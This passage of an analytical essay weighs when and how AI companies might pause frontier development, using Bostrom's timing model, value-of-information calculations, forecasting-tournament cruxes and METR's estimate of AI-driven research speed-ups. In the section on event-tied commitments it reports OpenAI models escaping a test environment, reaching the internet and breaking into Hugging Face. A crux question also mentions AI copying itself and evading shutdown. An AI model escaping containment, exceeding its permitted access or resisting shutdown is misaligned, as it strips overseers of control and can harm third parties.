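or immediately if this is negative. Rearranging it gives a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Beyond that point, more people die while waiting than the extra safety would save. The table combines this level of risk with the delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

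| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate. When the research is very fast, a short delay is enough to finish the work, and when it is very slow, a short delay can also be best because waiting achieves little.

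Even if a company knew its starting risk exactly, the best delay in this model can depend heavily on other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount the future by 3% a year. It drops to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people are also moderately averse to gambling with the life they have. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero before these changes, 29 years with discounting, zero again once the better life is added, and 4.4 years once the aversion to gambling is added.

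The formula doesn't include a forecast of when superintelligence will become possible, but the length of the pause can depend on one. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 10% a year whether or not anyone can build the system yet. The best launch date is then 9.4 years away on every timeline. Someone who expects the technology in two years should want a pause of about 7.4 years, while someone who expects it in eight should want one of about 1.4 years, and someone who expects it in ten has no reason to want a pause.

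That result depends on safety improving at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to improve fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. The best pause is then often between a few months and a few years, starting once the system exists, and in many of his scenarios it is better to reach that point sooner. This supports Erdil's preference for waiting more than Kokotajlo's preference for slowing down now, provided that someone can pause at that point.

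In another version, nobody knows the risk in advance, and each safety test fails with a probability equal to the true risk at the time. The best plan is then for a company to launch early if its system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. The tests are too weak to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they help identify clearly terrible systems.

Häggström, a critic of the paper, regards it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Its biggest limitation is that it excludes future generations. People who die during a one-year delay lose everything, but the delay removes very little of a future that could last for millions of years, whereas extinction would remove all of it. Bostrom's own 2003 work found that, when future generations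 count, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. Two people with the same timeline and the same estimate of the risk could therefore want pauses of one year and 50 years if only the second counts future generations.

### Pausing alone

A company can control only its own research, so a pause may just give its lead to a competitor. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, which only companies with a lead and some market power can spare. In this view, if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker's timeline is a separate reason to oppose a pause now, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years.

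Decker was supporting the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander still supports a global pause, and finds the practical differences between the two sides smaller than they first appear. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

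His fallback is more controversial. As Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies would extend their lead as far as possible, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. During the pause, they would work on making one AI safe and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to win the race because "we are the good guys". He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but every company can believe it is the responsible one.

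The fallback also depends on a lead that may not exist. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company three months ahead can pause for two months and still be in front, but it can't pause for several years, as many of the delays in his table would require. If Christiano is right about security, theft could wipe out the lead when the company needs it to pause.

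Bostrom nevertheless considers a pause by the leader relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is less likely to become permanent.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a leading AI company would start alone and end if no one else paused. The company would announce that it had stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller research aimed at new capabilities. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.

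How good a bet this is depends on the chance q that the others follow. Suppose that trying for a month costs the company 1 unit if nobody does, and that a joint pause is worth 20 if the acceleration is coming and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worthwhile if

q × 20p > 1 − q.

If p is 50%, a short trial is worthwhile when q, the chance that competitors would join, is above 9%. That threshold rises to 20% if p is 20%, and to a third if p is 10%. A trial is therefore worthwhile under all three forecasts if the company thinks q is 50%, but under none of them if it thinks q is 5%. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that a short trial is easier to justify than an open-ended pause because the company risks only a month of its lead.

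A company could instead promise to pause if its competitors do. Irving doubts that this is strictly easier to arrange, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing and why, which he thinks they rarely do.

Lifland accepts that American companies can't solve the problem alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty.

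### Commitments tied to events and to forecasts

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 didn't require anyone to agree on a timeline. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, as a host explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated. Patel (2026) interviewed one of the investigators in *Ajeya Cotra*, under the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, Axios reported that month.

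OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both support a halt like this, because it responds to something that has already gone wrong. But a halt of 11 days, while long enough to fix a leak in a test environment, is too short to solve alignment.

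Companies have been much vaguer about slowing down in response to their own forecasts. On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to pace itself, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already dissented. The companies wanted the government to make any slowdown binding on everyone, so agreeing committed none of them to go first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Amodei's November essay sets out what legislation should include and lists steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own judgment, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when Anthropic had broken it.

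A company could make a more precise promise by tying it to how much AI speeds up its research, but the available measurements are poor. In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. If Google had promised to pause once AI significantly accelerated its research, people could reasonably disagree about whether that had happened.

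METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same problem. Its range was too wide to show whether the company had crossed a limit of, say, twice the historical pace.

Forecasts can justify a pause before anything goes wrong, but they are less stable. A company that had promised to pause whenever the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely within two years would have had to pause in November, largely because of one report. Its managers would also have a strong incentive to find a forecaster with longer timelines. Christiano's proposal avoids part of this difficulty because only the start of the pause depends on a forecast. The pause ends when companies can protect their secrets, which outsiders could at least try to check.

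Whether a company can wait for a warning before it slows down depends on how likely the warning is to come in time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that something alarming but survivable would happen before a dangerous acceleration, and that the company would then stop. A forecaster who thinks the acceleration is 50% likely should put the risk of one without warning at 20%, and a forecaster who thinks it is 20% likely should put that risk at 8%. If pausing now is worthwhile above 10%, the first forecaster should favor pausing and the second should favor waiting. If the chance of a warning is 90%, the risks fall to 5% and 2%, and both should favor waiting. The Hugging Face break-in shows that warnings can happen, but a company that relies on them also has to notice the next one and be willing to stop for longer than 11 days.

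## Deciding whether to gather evidence, hedge or act

People whose timelines point to different choices can gather evidence before deciding, or hedge by taking a smaller step that does fairly well under both forecasts. Whether either is better than acting now depends on how the evidence could change their decision and what could go wrong in the meantime.

### What evidence is worth

The expected value of perfect information is the most that anyone should pay to learn the truth before choosing. Someone who will learn the arrival date can pick the best option for that date, while everyone else has to pick one option for all dates. The difference in expected payoff is

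value of perfect information = E[max u(a, t)] − max E[u(a, t)],

where u(a, t) is the payoff of option a if the milestone arrives at time t, E is the expected value over arrival times and "max" picks the best option.

The precaution from the discussion of Brier scores costs $30 million and prevents a loss of $100 million if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029. A forecaster who gives that a 20% chance, as Erdil roughly does, should not buy the precaution and has an expected loss of $20 million. With perfect information, the forecaster would buy it only when it was needed, at an expected cost of $6 million, so the information is worth $14 million. A forecaster at 50%, close to Kokotajlo's view, should buy the precaution. Perfect information would cut that forecaster's expected cost from $30 million to $15 million, so it is worth $15 million. The two forecasters should therefore be willing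 to pay almost the same amount for perfect information, even though only the second should buy the precaution without it.

Real evidence is imperfect. If a study will produce some finding x, its value is

value of a study = E[max E[u(a, t) | x]] − max E[u(a, t)],

where the inner expectation uses the forecast as revised by x, and the outer one averages over the possible findings. Suppose a study raises an alarm 80% of the time if the explosion is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. It would move the first forecaster from 20% to either 50% or 6%, and the second from 50% to either 80% or 20%. Each should then buy the precaution only after an alarm, which makes the study worth $6.4 million to the first and $5 million to the second.

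If the precaution costs only $5 million, the study is worth nothing, even though it moves both forecasts just as far. The switch point is now 5%, and every possible revised forecast is above it, so both forecasters should buy the precaution whatever the study finds. Evidence can also be worth little when it does change the choice. If the precaution costs $30 million again, a finding that lowers someone's forecast from 31% to 29% makes it better not to buy, but that saves only $1 million.

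These values don't yet include the cost of waiting. Suppose the study costs $2 million, and a tenth of possible explosions would happen before the precaution is ready if the forecaster waits for the study. The forecaster at 20% gains $2.8 million by waiting. The forecaster at 50% loses $1 million by waiting and should buy the precaution now. Waiting costs the second forecaster more because they think an explosion during the delay is more likely.

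### Questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which evidence would change the views of people who disagree about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

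The skeptics and the concerned group barely converged. The skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Timelines were part of the dispute. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, which were 22 and 427 years away in 2023.

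The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. For a crux c, the institute's value of information is

VOI = P(c) × KL(forecast if c, forecast now) + P(not c) × KL(forecast if not c, forecast now).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so VOI is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score to improve from learning the answer. Dividing VOI by the expected gain from learning whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage of the maximum. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing this would raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to 15.7%, the question scores about 2% of the maximum.

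A second measure, the value of discrimination, is the expected fall in disagreement between two people:

VOD = D now − [q × D if c + (1 − q) × D if not c].

D is the sum of the divergences between their forecasts in both directions, and q combines their probabilities for c by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means they expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Value to concerned group (% of maximum) | Value to skeptics (% of maximum) | Expected effect on disagreement |
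|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35 | 0.90 | Falls by 5% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43 | 0 | Rises by 10% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 0.43 | 1.15 | Falls by 0.6% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0 | 0 | Falls by 0.1% |

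The figures are medians, so they don't all describe the same people. In one pair, a skeptic given the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant given the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Learning the result would narrow their disagreement on average because they both think METR is more likely not to find these abilities.

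The rankings are uncertain because the groups were small and participants spent ten minutes or less on most questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, they found that much of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions in a companion study, *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events at successive dates that were at least 10% likely and would substantially raise that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Questions about large-scale deaths from AI scored best, at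 6.3% of the maximum. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. The raters made some of their judgments in under a minute. They were also mostly skeptical, so a more worried group might rank the questions differently.

Later publications give little reason to expect discussion alone to settle the dispute. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion in the larger 2022 tournament also did little to change either side's views.

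Both of the institute's measures track beliefs rather than decisions. The logarithmic score averages over many switch points, so a question with a high VOI would help with many possible precautions, but perhaps not the one under consideration. By this measure, the study in the earlier example achieves 28% of the maximum for the forecaster at 50%, five times what the best question achieved for the median concerned participant. The study is still worth nothing when the precaution costs $5 million.

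Reducing disagreement is a different goal from improving decisions. Answering the question about alignment researchers would widen the gap between the groups, but a concerned funder could still have good reason to pay for the answer. Conversely, one skeptic thought that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most people. For anyone who shares that view, getting the two groups to agree would not improve policy.

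### Tests named in advance

The forecasters in the 2023 timelines dialogue made an early attempt to name such evidence. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which a better model than GPT-4 arrived in early 2024 and became a popular general-purpose agent later that year. The participants then discussed how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027. Some of the stages did happen, but a few months later than in the scenario.

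Cotra later explained that her timelines had shortened because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. But she had also expected assistants that could book flights and do the shopping, and she took their absence as a reason for longer timelines. Kokotajlo hardly counted that absence as evidence, because he had never thought that superintelligence by 2027 required shopping assistants in 2024. People can therefore agree on what happened and still update their forecasts differently, unless they have said beforehand how likely it was under each view.

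Kokotajlo and Erdil came closer to doing this over dinner. By Kokotajlo's account, the test was whether AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need to run his experiments, since he designs experiments but doesn't code. He thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

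Suppose Kokotajlo's view gives a 70% chance of success within four years and Erdil's gives 10%. Success would then shift the odds toward Kokotajlo's view by a factor of seven, and failure would shift them toward Erdil's by a factor of three. The deadline is late 2027, but Kokotajlo has probably won already. Greenblatt's AI setup was completing simple safety projects by spring 2026, although Greenblatt can code. Erdil's median has also moved much closer. The test was good for comparing forecasts, but neither of them tied a decision to its result.

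### The revision of November 2026

The most influential recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

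That fits the 1.7-fold speed-up the AI Futures Project inferred, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. But if AI's share is 80% throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3, its contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4. METR's overall estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, since METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

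Lifland and colleagues used the estimate to filter their existing model's runs, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, and simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability, so the filtered forecast relies on unusual runs, and the group could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. The simpler methods better support a date in 2027 because they depend less on that model.

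Some of the news was available in April, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. Mowshowitz argues that people should have made many of these updates months ago, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing.

The AI Futures Project's main recommendation changed less than its forecast. In July it had already proposed a delay until 2040, and in November it mainly added that a pause or substantial slowdown was "incredibly urgent". If METR had found almost no acceleration, the group would probably have given much the same advice. Kokotajlo would probably have kept something like his August forecast of an even chance of an SAR before 2029, which the group already considered early enough to justify a long delay. METR's estimate may still have helped persuade other people.

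Choices with deadlines changed more. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, a safety project due at the end of 2027 would probably finish before an SAR arrived, but under the November forecast it would probably finish too late.

The estimate also matters to Anthropic because it is close to a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of earlier models, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it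 plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. A more precise measurement could change what Anthropic's policy requires, so it would be more useful to the company than to someone who already wants a pause.

### Whether people need better timelines

Some campaigners for a pause think forecasts are already good enough. They argue that AI has been too dangerous and too close for years, that a strong plan works on any plausible timeline, and that a plan upset by every new forecast was too fragile. They also point to wasted effort that the formulas leave out. Some people have abandoned projects that would have been most useful around 2029, then spent months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

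Others agree that people plan too much around a median year, but argue that narrower forecasts would change political strategy. Better forecasts could show whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI, and whether the people who make them will remember arguments from 2025. They would help a student decide whether to start a long degree and a philanthropist decide when to spend. They could also persuade officials who haven't followed AI closely. The campaigners doubt that forecasts would persuade these officials, because they think forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble over dates.

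People who disagree about whether better timeline forecasts are worth seeking can both be right, because they may face different decisions. If someone would campaign for a pause at any probability from 5% to 95%, a forecast within that range won't affect that choice. But the same campaigner must also decide whether to lobby the present Congress or build a movement for the next one. Suppose the movement would achieve twice as much as lobbying if the crucial decisions come after 2028, and nothing otherwise. Lobbying is better if the chance that those decisions come by the end of 2028 is above 50%. If that chance is 20%, perfect information would raise what the campaign expects to achieve by an eighth, and at 50% it would raise it by half. A campaigner whose estimate is near 50% therefore has good reason to seek better forecasts, even if no forecast would change the demand for a pause.

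### Combining forecasts

If no evidence the planner can practically gather will settle the dispute, the planner can combine the forecasts. One method averages the probabilities. Another averages the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A third averages the logarithms of the years remaining at each percentile, as Greenblatt did with medians when he placed his forecast between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's. The table applies all three methods to lognormal forecasts with medians of 4 and 13 years and σ = 1.

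| Forecast | Arrival within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 4 years | 8.3% | 24% | 82% | 98% |
| Median of 13 years | 0.5% | 3% | 40% | 80% |
| Average of probabilities | 4.4% | 14% | 61% | 89% |
| Average of log-odds | 2.1% | 9% | 63% | 93% |
| Average of log dates | 2.4% | 10% | 63% | 92% |

All three combined forecasts have a median of 7.2 years, but averaging the probabilities gives about twice the chance of arrival within a year that the other two methods give. A precaution that costs 3% of the loss it would prevent in the next year is worth buying if the probabilities are averaged, but not under the other methods.

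The choice of method for combining forecasts matters even more when one forecaster is very confident. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. Their average is 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. One skeptic entered 0.0000001%, then said this was a typo and changed it to 0.0001%. Averaging either number with a concerned participant's 30% gives 15%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.065% with the corrected forecast and 0.002% with the typo, which is about 30 times lower.

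Averaging two forecasters' dates can produce a forecast that neither believes. With medians of 4 and 13 years and a σ of only 0.3, each forecaster gives about a 15% chance of arrival between 5.5 and 9.5 years from now. Averaging their log dates raises that chance to 64%. A planner who used the result would prepare mainly for years that both forecasters consider unlikely.

Averaging log-odds has an advantage when forecasters agree about what new evidence means. If a finding triples everyone's odds, the combined odds also triple. Rosenberg and colleagues chose this method, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, partly because they consider probabilities more multiplicative than additive. The method also gives consistent answers for an event and its opposite, but so does a simple average of probabilities.

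When choosing between options, averaging probabilities is usually safer. If the payoffs are fixed, an option's expected value under the average forecast is exactly the average of its expected values under the two forecasts. A serious chance of early arrival therefore keeps its full weight, even if the other forecaster dismisses it. But the weights should change as evidence comes in. Three years without arrival would favour the 13-year forecast over the 4-year one by about 1.5 to 1, so a planner who began with equal weights should then give the later forecast about 60%.

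### When a mixed plan is better

Hedging helps when part of a precaution provides a larger share of the protection than of the cost. Suppose an $8 million version of the $30 million precaution would prevent half the loss, and upgrading it to the full version would cost another $22 million. The table gives each plan's expected cost, including any remaining losses, in millions of dollars. The study has the same accuracy, price and delay as before, and anyone who commissions it buys or upgrades the precaution only after an alarm.

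| Plan | Explosion 20% likely | Explosion 50% likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Buy the full precaution now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Buy only the cheap version | 18 | 33 | 25.5 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 17.2 | 31 | 24.1 |
| Buy the cheap version, then decide after the study | 19.8 | 28 | 23.9 |

The forecaster at 50% should buy the full precaution at once if there is no cheap version. If there is one, that forecaster can buy it and wait for the study, because it would halve the damage from an explosion in the meantime. The forecaster at 20% should still wait for the study without buying anything. If they have to share one plan and give their forecasts equal weight, buying the cheap version and then waiting for the study is the best choice by a small margin.

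A mixed plan has no such advantage if half the protection costs half as much. At $15 million, the smaller precaution would have an expected cost of $32.5 million under the average forecast, compared with $30 million for full protection. Some measures also do nothing until they are complete, like earthworks that might divert lava from a town. Better security at an AI company is a more promising hedge because it makes theft harder straight away.
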